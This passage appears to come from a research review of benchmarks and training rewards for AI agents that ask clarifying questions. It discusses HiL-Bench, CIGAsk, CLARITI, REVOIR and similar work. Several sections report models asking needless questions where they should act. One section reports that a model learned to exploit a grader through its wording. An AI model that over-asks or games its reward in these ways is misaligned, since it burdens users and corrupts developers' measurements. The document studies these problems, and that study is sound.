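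Without a warning in the prompt that questions might be ambiguous, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41%, compared with 81% on unambiguous questions. With the warning, average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, but Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 39.8% to 38.9% even though it asked nearly twice as many questions.

Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93% of the time. Agents that guessed succeeded 57% of the time after at most three searches and 52% after more. Tao and colleagues infer that the agents that guessed after more searching had often found several candidates but didn't ask which was right. The small difference between the two guessing groups could also arise if agents search more when a step is hard.

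The advantage of asking is much larger. Taken at face value, it means q − p is about 0.36, so a question would be worthwhile unless its burden exceeded about a third of the value of a correct result. But the agents chose when to ask, and may have done so when a reply was especially likely to help.

### The software around the model

An agent's score for asking also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six versions in which a goal, context or constraint was ambiguous or missing.

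In the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with Codex, NanoBot or OpenClaw. With NullClaw excluded, the differences between harnesses nearly disappear, and the choice of model matters more. The effect of the harness also varies by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with NullClaw and 3% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (11%) than with OpenClaw (19%). Results from a benchmark that uses only one harness could therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

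Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run with a question usually counted as unfinished. On this measure, Codex had a success rate of 22.2% and NullClaw 19.9%. Huang and colleagues then estimated what the rates would have been with replies. For each run with a question, they substituted the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. This raised Codex to 29.6% and NullClaw to 36.0%, putting NullClaw ahead.

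The observed scores give a question no benefit, while the estimate assumes a perfect reply and no penalty for asking. A fair score would fall somewhere between the two. NullClaw's agents asked questions in a share of runs 15.9 percentage points higher than Codex's and gained a 6.4-point lead, so they would stay ahead unless each run with a question lost more than 6.4 ÷ 15.9 = 0.40 of a success. That is eight times the burden of 0.05 assumed for the official.

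### Tasks where asking is a mistake

A request can leave out information that the agent doesn't need. For example, a group may be choosing between two apartments when one member hasn't said which they prefer. If the same apartment wins either way, the agent should choose it without asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,320 tasks of this kind in matched pairs. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement that can't be met. An agent that always asks fails at least one task in every pair.

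GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the tasks and in both halves of 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks. On this benchmark, these recent models intervened too much rather than too little. The tasks are compact logic problems that list asking as an option, so they encourage asking more than most agents' tasks do.

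Li and colleagues also tested a separate set of 540 pairs with instructions that spelled out exactly what a response should contain, and GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Unclear test instructions can therefore account for some of what looks like poor judgement about asking.

### One agent under several scores

A hypothetical agent shows how much the choice of score matters. It gets ten tasks, five that are each missing a necessary detail and the same five with that detail supplied. In this example, any agent succeeds when it has all the information and guesses right half the time when it doesn't. The hypothetical agent asks useful questions about three of the missing details and guesses the other two, getting one right. It also asks useless questions on two of the complete tasks. The table compares it with an agent that never asks and one that asks a single,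 well-aimed question on every task.

| Score | Three useful, two useless | Never asks | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results, nobody replies | 4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Threshold points at t = 0.75, nobody replies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct results, user replies | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |
| The same, minus 0.05 per question | 8.75 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| The same, minus 0.25 per question | 7.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| F1 for deciding when to ask | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 |
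| Pairs with both decisions right, out of 5 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each scoring method determines how asking a question affects an agent's score, usually without stating it. If nobody replies, an agent here loses half a point for asking on an incomplete task and a full point for asking on a complete one. If the user replies and only the result counts, as with DiscoBench's accuracy score, a useless question carries no penalty and the agent that always asks ranks first.

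F1 has a less obvious price. DiscoBench reports it separately from accuracy, and it can be written as

F1 = 2 × useful ÷ (2 × useful + useless + missed).

A useless question therefore lowers the score exactly as much as a missed gap does. HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 has the same property if each useful question fills one gap. But with a burden of 0.05 per question, asking a useless question loses 0.05 here, while failing to ask a useful one loses 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, nine times as much. Counting pairs also treats the two mistakes alike, though it stops an agent from winning by always asking.

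RegretBench deducts points for questions, but the paper doesn't give the rate per token or the size of the individual penalties. The deduction also applies to long answers. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and still lost at least 0.12 points, about as much as GPT-4.1, which asked 1.2 questions per conversation. The deduction therefore doesn't isolate the burden of being asked a question, though it may be a reasonable measure of reading time.

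RegretBench has no complete requests either, and its normalized regret would be hard to apply to them. When there is nothing to gain by asking, the formula divides by almost zero, so one needless question produces an enormous score. Averaging the rewards before dividing would avoid this.

A benchmark that states its charge for asking lets readers see a choice that can decide which agent wins. In the invented example, the agent that always asks wins if the charge is below 0.2, the one that never asks wins if it is above 0.3, and the mixed agent wins in between. A benchmark could publish results at several charges, much as Kalai and colleagues propose several thresholds. Putting the charge in the prompt is riskier, since You and colleagues found that models often chose badly when given the odds and prices of help as plain numbers.

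### Simulated users and planted gaps

People are often less helpful than simulated users. They ignore questions, misread them or don't know the answer. Ta and colleagues tested part of this by making their simulated user vague or self-contradictory. Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 with a cooperative user to 0.43 with a vague one and 0.40 with a contradictory one. Llama 4 Maverick's fell less, from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49. The two models scored almost the same with the cooperative user, so testing with that user alone would have missed a substantial difference.

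Unhelpful users make asking less valuable, but it can still be worthwhile. If only half of users replied and agents otherwise guessed, the apparent gain of 0.36 in DiscoBench would fall to 0.18, still well above a burden of 0.05. Simulations can also undervalue asking. RegretBench's software sometimes rejects a useful question that a person would have understood. In DiscoBench, one model both plays the user and judges each step, so a single misunderstanding could affect both the reply and the score. Researchers could check these simulations by putting a sample of the agents' questions to real people, and Ta and colleagues plan a validation with human users.

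Planted gaps are a more serious problem in some tasks. In one DiscoBench question, the researchers replaced "Land of Windmills", meaning the Netherlands, with "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that no country has. Real users seldom misremember things this way. In an AM-Bench scheduling task, the researchers removed a rule against opening restricted material and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, then checked its actions against the original rule. Given those instructions, a careful employee might not have asked for clarification. No agent succeeded in any run with a missing constraint, and agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs.

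RegretBench has a subtler bias because it leaves out requests with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for, and treats the possible readings of the rest as equally likely. In ordinary use, one reading is often more common than the others, which makes guessing safer, so the results are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often users would benefit from a question. Conversations in which users later supplied a missing detail, like those Wen and colleagues collected, would be a more natural source of tasks.

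### Whether the main leaderboards will change

A better benchmark has little influence if developers keep competing on the old ones. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 Stanford report that found hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". They propose rescoring established tests, which has precedents in human exams. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT and GRE once did.

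Developers might accept stated thresholds more readily than hidden penalties, because a cautious model no longer has to score lower on accuracy. In a new SimpleQA comparison with o4-mini, the more cautious GPT-5-mini was again less accurate under the usual instructions, 16.0% against 20.6%. When told that only correct answers counted, it guessed at nearly all the questions and was more accurate than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%. However, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

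Anthropic has partly moved away from plain accuracy. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. This score accounts for abstention but not for clarifying questions. Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard that does cover questions, HiL-Bench, but separately from the usual coding scores. Converting the coding tests themselves is feasible, since Vijayvargiya and colleagues and Pu and colleagues have done it on a small scale.

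## Training rewards that pay for useful questions

A fairer benchmark can show that a model asks too little, but developers still have to train the model to ask. Researchers have tried rewarding the result that follows a reply, the question itself, the information gained by asking, and admissions of ignorance. Nearly all of these experiments use small open models and simulated users. Each reward also sets a penalty for asking, and in at least one of them the penalty is so small that a model scores higher by asking a pointless question than by promptly giving a correct answer.

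### Rating the result after the reply

The simplest way to fix preference ratings is to delay them until the user has replied. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* takes this approach. For each request, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users who wanted different things replied to each question, and a second model wrote the final answers. A response's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers used these scores to pair better responses with worse ones, favoring the direct answer in ties, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

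To test whether the delay mattered, they also ranked the clarifying questions with an ordinary reward model, which judged them before any reply. The F1 score in the table, out of 100, compares the system's answers with those the users expected.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks, trained on examples | Always asks, ranked before the reply | Always asks, ranked after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
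| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking after the reply scored 4 to 6 points higher than ranking before it. The ordinary reward model helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the other two models, so it was poor at predicting which questions would be useful.

The gain over answering directly is probably inflated. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, which need no clarification, rose from 25.4 to 38.3 when it asked a question first, slightly more than its score on ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that asking questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user knew the expected answer when it replied, and the researchers discarded only replies that contained that answer, so the remaining replies may have contained clues.

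Those models had to ask every time. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it asked a question on about 12% of requests after training on examples and 56% after training on the delayed ratings. The ratings did little for its judgement of when to ask. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. The ratings rewarded any question that led to a right answer, whether or not the model had spotted an ambiguity.

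The model may have asked too little, even though it asked 56% of the time. It scored 24.3 when it could choose whether to ask and 32.8 when it always asked. If we treat these scores as success rates and subtract a penalty of 0.05 per question, always asking still scores higher, at about 0.28 compared with about 0.22. Clues from the simulated users could account for some of that difference.

The method penalizes asking only through its rule about ties. It ranks a question that satisfies 90% of users above a direct answer that satisfies 88%, although the direct answer would be the better choice if asking carried a burden of 0.05. DPO also learns from that pair much as it would if the question had satisfied 90% and the answer 10%. Subtracting the burden before comparing the scores would correct the ranking, but DPO would still largely ignore the size of the gap between them.

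### Paying for each question

A reward can also go to the question directly. The team that built HiL-Bench, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), wanted to train a model to do better on their Ask-F1 score, but a single score at the end of a long task gives little guidance about which questions were good. They split it into smaller rewards:

- +0.3 for a question that targets one of the task's planted gaps
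- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent asked about

One copy of Qwen3 32B, an open model, was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. Both were then tested on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Both copies asked about more of the gaps, asked a smaller share of irrelevant questions, and solved more tasks. The increase in solved tasks is the most encouraging result, because the agent was rewarded only for its questions, and the answers evidently helped it do the work.

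The copy trained on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though each improved more on the kind it had trained on. Elfeki and colleagues call this their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That is plausible, but every training and test task had three to five gaps, so a model that had merely learned to expect several gaps and ask narrow questions about them would also improve on both kinds. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps would help separate the two explanations. The test sets are also so small that a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

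### When a poor question still pays

The rewards in HiL-Bench's training are generous to weak questions. Suppose a question has a chance f of targeting a gap. Counting only the rewards for individual questions, it pays on average when

0.3 × f − 0.1 × (1 − f) > 0,

which is true when f is above 25%. The final reward lowers this further. In a task with four gaps, each gap found adds another 0.25, so a useful question earns 0.55 in total. The question then pays when

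0.55 × f − 0.1 × (1 − f) > 0,

or when f is above about 15%.

Now suppose the agent ranking schools has five small doubts, such as whether to include private schools, and each has a 20% chance of being a real gap. If it asks about all five, on average one question is useful and four are not. Its average reward is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, so training encourages it to ask all five.

The agent's questions are worth asking only if the useful answer helps the official more than all five questions burden them. At 0.05 per question, five questions impose a total burden of 0.25. If the one useful answer raises the chance of a correct ranking by 0.5, the official comes out 0.25 ahead. If it raises the chance by only 0.1, the official is 0.15 worse off. The agent's reward is 0.15 in both cases. This mismatch matters less in HiL-Bench, which includes only gaps that ruin the result. A developer who used the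 same rewards on ordinary requests, where many gaps are minor, would train the agent to bother people with questions that aren't worth answering.

The rewards can also rank agents differently from Ask-F1, the score they are meant to improve. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks one good question and stops earns a reward of 0.55 and has an Ask-F1 of 40%. An agent that asks 20 questions, 16 of them useless, and finds all four gaps earns 0.6 and has an Ask-F1 of 33%. Training would favour the second agent despite its lower Ask-F1.

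Raising the penalty for a useless question is an easy correction. If the penalty were 0.55 instead of 0.1, asking a question in a four-gap task would raise the expected reward only if the question had a better than even chance of being useful. But a fixed penalty can't account for how much the answer matters, and too high a penalty would make agents stop asking, which is the problem the reward was meant to fix.

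### Penalizing early answers

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, used much larger penalties. They took questions with known answers and removed or blurred the details needed to answer them, keeping a checklist of what was missing. Another set kept the details but added false claims for the model to correct. The model had three turns and had to answer on the last. Before that, a judging model gave these rewards:

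| What the model does before its last turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that targets nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and yet another question lost 2.

After training on questions with missing details, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 61.5% of such questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It completed the whole checklist before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%, and kept asking after it had everything in only 3% of cases. A second copy, trained on the false claims, more often continued asking needlessly, with at least one unnecessary question in 46% of the conversations that contained such claims.

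Some of the improvement in accuracy did not come from asking, since the trained model's accuracy on complete medical exam questions in MedQA also rose, from 65% to 94%. The rise in cleared checklists is therefore better evidence that it had learned to ask.

The reward strongly encourages unnecessary questions. An early answer loses 2 points even if it is right, while a pointless question loses only 0.8, so a model that already knows the answer does 1.2 points better by asking something useless. Since every training question had something missing or false in it, the model never practised answering a clear request immediately. On IN3, a separate collection of clear and vague tasks, the original model answered every clear task directly, but the trained copies did so only 62.5% and 50% of the time. This drop is consistent with the rewards, but its size is uncertain because all the rates for clear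 tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were very few of them, perhaps only eight.

Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious habit that developers can tune to suit the interruptions users will accept. An obvious way to tune it would be to add complete questions to the training and reward the model for answering them immediately.

### Paying for the information in the reply

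Checklists take effort to produce and treat every item as equally useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure instead how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, keeps a frozen copy of the model that doesn't change during training. After each question and reply, it calculates

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation) − log P(correct answer, given the same conversation without the reply),

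where P is the probability that the frozen copy assigns. If a reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The model receives 0.3 times the gain, here 0.42. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing, and one that lowers it loses a little.

One of the paper's examples asks for an amount from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the right figure. Only a specific question like the trained model's produces much information gain.

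Information gain can't reward a question that the model never asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation, alongside an ordinary reward for the final answer. The model gains 0.3 if it asked about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly brings neither a bonus nor a penalty.

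Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with and without each part, using financial questions about tables and text. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous.

| Reward for the final answer, plus | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking | Answer score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
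| Ambiguity bonus | 76% | 17% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The bonus mostly changes when the model asks, and information gain mostly makes its questions more useful. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the effect of the bonus is far too large to be due to chance alone.

In the top row, training with a reward for correct answers led the model to ask about only 9% of ambiguous requests, even though a simulated user was there to reply and there was no general penalty for asking. On the incentive view, those conditions should produce many questions, perhaps too many. The rate probably stayed low because the model never asked in tests before this stage, despite having trained on example conversations that contained clarifying questions, so there were few questions for the reward to reinforce.

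The model asks questions on about 26% of clear requests, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. Out of 1,000 requests like these, about 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask about 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones, so about 60% of the requests it asked about would have needed no question. The reward may contribute to this, because it subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear request but can add as much as 0.6 for information gain when the reply is informative. These figures are only a rough guide, since training rescales the parts of the reward before combining them. Still, removing information gain from the reward reduced needless asking from 26% to 17%.

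The same rewards worked better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so this method doesn't always lead to high rates of needless asking. The Qwen model asked 6% to 9% of the time on general trivia questions, which were not part of its training.

When Li and colleagues let the model being trained judge its own questions, instead of using a frozen reference copy, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its overall answer score fell to 0.61. They suggest that the standard for a useful reply shifts as the model changes, which makes the reward inconsistent. CIGAsk also requires every training question to be labeled with its correct answer and whether it is ambiguous. Such labels exist for short factual questions but would be hard to produce for a report or a large piece of software.

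### Fewer questions about software

Running a coding agent to the end of a task every time it asks a question would make training very slow. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided this by training a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a coding agent starts work. To decide what to reward, they removed different kinds of information from real software problem reports and measured how the agent's success changed. Details of the error seemed to matter most, although the margins of error for the different kinds of information overlapped.

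CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of its questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that differ from one another and from its questions about other reports
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contains the answer
- the average importance of the information its questions ask for

A set of questions that scores poorly on an early item gets no credit for later items. Otherwise, the model could score well by asking for information already in the report, which any user could provide.

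The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports with information removed. They used the same coding agent each time, and a simulated user answered questions using the full report.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
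| CLARITI, no reward for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full report supplied) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It scored 1.2 points higher, a difference of three tasks. CLARITI directed 26% of its questions at the error, compared with 10% for GPT-5, so better questions may be why it needed fewer.

The reasons for its success are less clear than the comparison suggests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say the version with no reward for answerable questions failed because its useless questions confused the coding agent. But the two versions with one reward removed each asked about 0.85 questions per task that the simulated user could answer, and one solved 24.4% of tasks while the other solved 32.0%. GPT-5 Nano's questions also helped, even though they were no more answerable than those of the version that failed.

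CLARITI's gain is 4.8 percentage points per question, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. At the burden of 0.05 per question used for the official's request, the burden of CLARITI's three questions would roughly cancel out their benefit, and GPT-5's five would leave the user worse off. The relative burden of each question should be lower here, because a software fix is usually worth much more than a ranking of schools, and the questions arrive together, so they interrupt the user only once. But the number of questions still matters when success rates are equal, because each one adds to the user's burden.

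The reward has no penalty for each question, but it discourages weak questions because they lower the averages. CLARITI sometimes asked nothing, as it did for one report where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. But every report in the test was missing something, and the model asked before the agent had looked at the code. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve what a model asks, but it provides little evidence about when the model should interrupt.

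### Half credit for admitting ignorance

Reflection AI, which penalized needless questions in Beam's chat training, also gave the model partial credit for admitting that it didn't know a fact. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The expected score for answering equals the model's chance of being right, so the model scores higher on average by abstaining when that chance is below 0.5. This matches the scoring of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold set at 0.5.

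The reward couldn't work until the model sometimes abstained, and at first it rarely did. Reflection AI therefore began with examples in which two thirds of the responses were abstentions. For reinforcement learning, it chose questions to which the model gave a mixture of responses. If the model always abstained on a question or always answered it wrongly, every attempt would earn the same reward, so comparing them would not improve the model. An earlier version of the reward had five levels and gave partial credit for hedging, but the model learned to exploit the grader through its wording.

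Over training, Beam gave fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on the questions it already knew stayed about the same. It also became less likely to switch from abstaining to answering wrongly when told to reason for longer. Of the questions it abstained on at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before the reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. The tasks for this training made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

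But this reward doesn't teach a model to ask. Reflection AI removed ambiguous questions from the training, and there was no user to reply, so asking for clarification could earn no more than abstaining. A model with a 0.6 chance of correctly guessing what "overcrowded" means would guess, although a reply could raise that chance to 0.9.

Beam's training does offer a practical lesson for teaching questions, which is that a developer probably has to supply examples before rewards can help.

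### Estimating the value of a question during the task

An agent could also calculate whether to ask each time, with no extra training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a program called REVOIR that does this around an existing model. For a request such as the official's, it works roughly as follows:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
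2. It proposes some answers or actions and estimates how good each would be under each meaning.
3. It proposes some questions, imagines how the user would reply to each, and estimates how good its best action would be after the reply.
4. It subtracts the burden of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks only if the best question is still worth more than acting now.

This is the rule of asking when q − p exceeds c, using the model's own estimates. The calculation uses the expected quality of the result, so information that wouldn't change what the agent does adds nothing to the calculated value of asking.

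ADAPT is a simulation in which an agent cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR nearly matched an agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could also ask as they cooked, so the comparison, if anything, understates REVOIR's advantage.

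In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. REVOIR responded by asking less, and with Llama 3.1 8B it also needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Asking less makes sense when corrections are easy, because a draft is then often better than a question. Ordinary prompting did not produce the same judgement. With its reasoning effort set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra reasoning on its answer.

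The burdens in these tests were small. On the factual questions, a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 added no burden. In the cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the burden at 0.0005 per question, a hundredth of the figure assumed for the official. REVOIR asked few questions in the cooking tasks mainly because it estimated that more would help little, so the results don't show how it would behave with a busy user.

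The method also depends on the model generating the right possibilities. If none of its interpretations of "overcrowded" involves the building's capacity, and they all lead to much the same ranking, the method will rate a question as worthless and the agent will guess. The calculation can correct a tendency to answer too quickly, but it can't add a possibility the model didn't generate. It also looks only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Simulating the replies takes extra computing time, which a developer would have to pay for on every request, whereas training is paid for once.

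### Whether the methods teach when to ask or what to ask

| Method | When the model asks | What it asks | Clear requests in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the reply | More often, but hardly better targeted | More useful questions | Yes |
| HiL-Bench's reward | About more gaps; no test on complete tasks | Fewer irrelevant questions | No |
| Penalties for early answers | More often, including when it has no need to | More of the missing details | No |
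| CIGAsk | Much more often for ambiguous requests than clear ones | More useful questions | Yes |
| CLARITI | Little evidence | Fewer, more important questions | No |
| Beam's credit for abstaining | No effect shown | No effect shown | Yes |
| REVOIR | Only when it expects a benefit | The best of several candidates | No training |

Teaching a model to ask useful questions seems easier than teaching it when to ask. Every method that rewarded useful questions got more of them, even with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Teaching a model when to ask has worked less reliably, and CIGAsk provides the best evidence that training can do it. Its training data contained about five clear requests for every ambiguous one, and it penalized the model for asking about the clear ones. The training by Zhao and colleagues contained no clear requests, and their model then asked when it didn't need to. A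 model that never sees a clear request has no chance to learn when not to ask, though other differences between the studies could explain the result.

None of these studies tested its method with people who had their own work to finish. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest. Their human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was acceptable, which supports the simulation but doesn't show how people would react to the questions. The 180 people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues did answer an assistant's questions, but those questions were part of the experiment's design and didn't come from a model trained to ask.

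The simulated user can determine what the model learns. Li and colleagues repeated CIGAsk's training with a weaker model playing the user. In a check of eight of the weaker model's replies, only one matched what the user was supposed to want. The model trained with it asked about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the model trained with the original simulated user. Its questions may have been just as good, but the bad replies made them useless. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* suggests that impatience poses a similar danger, since the assistant trained with an impatient simulated user obtained fewer details from each answer. A developer who makes simulated users less helpful than real people could therefore train a model to ask too little, even if the reward penalizes each question by exactly the right amount.
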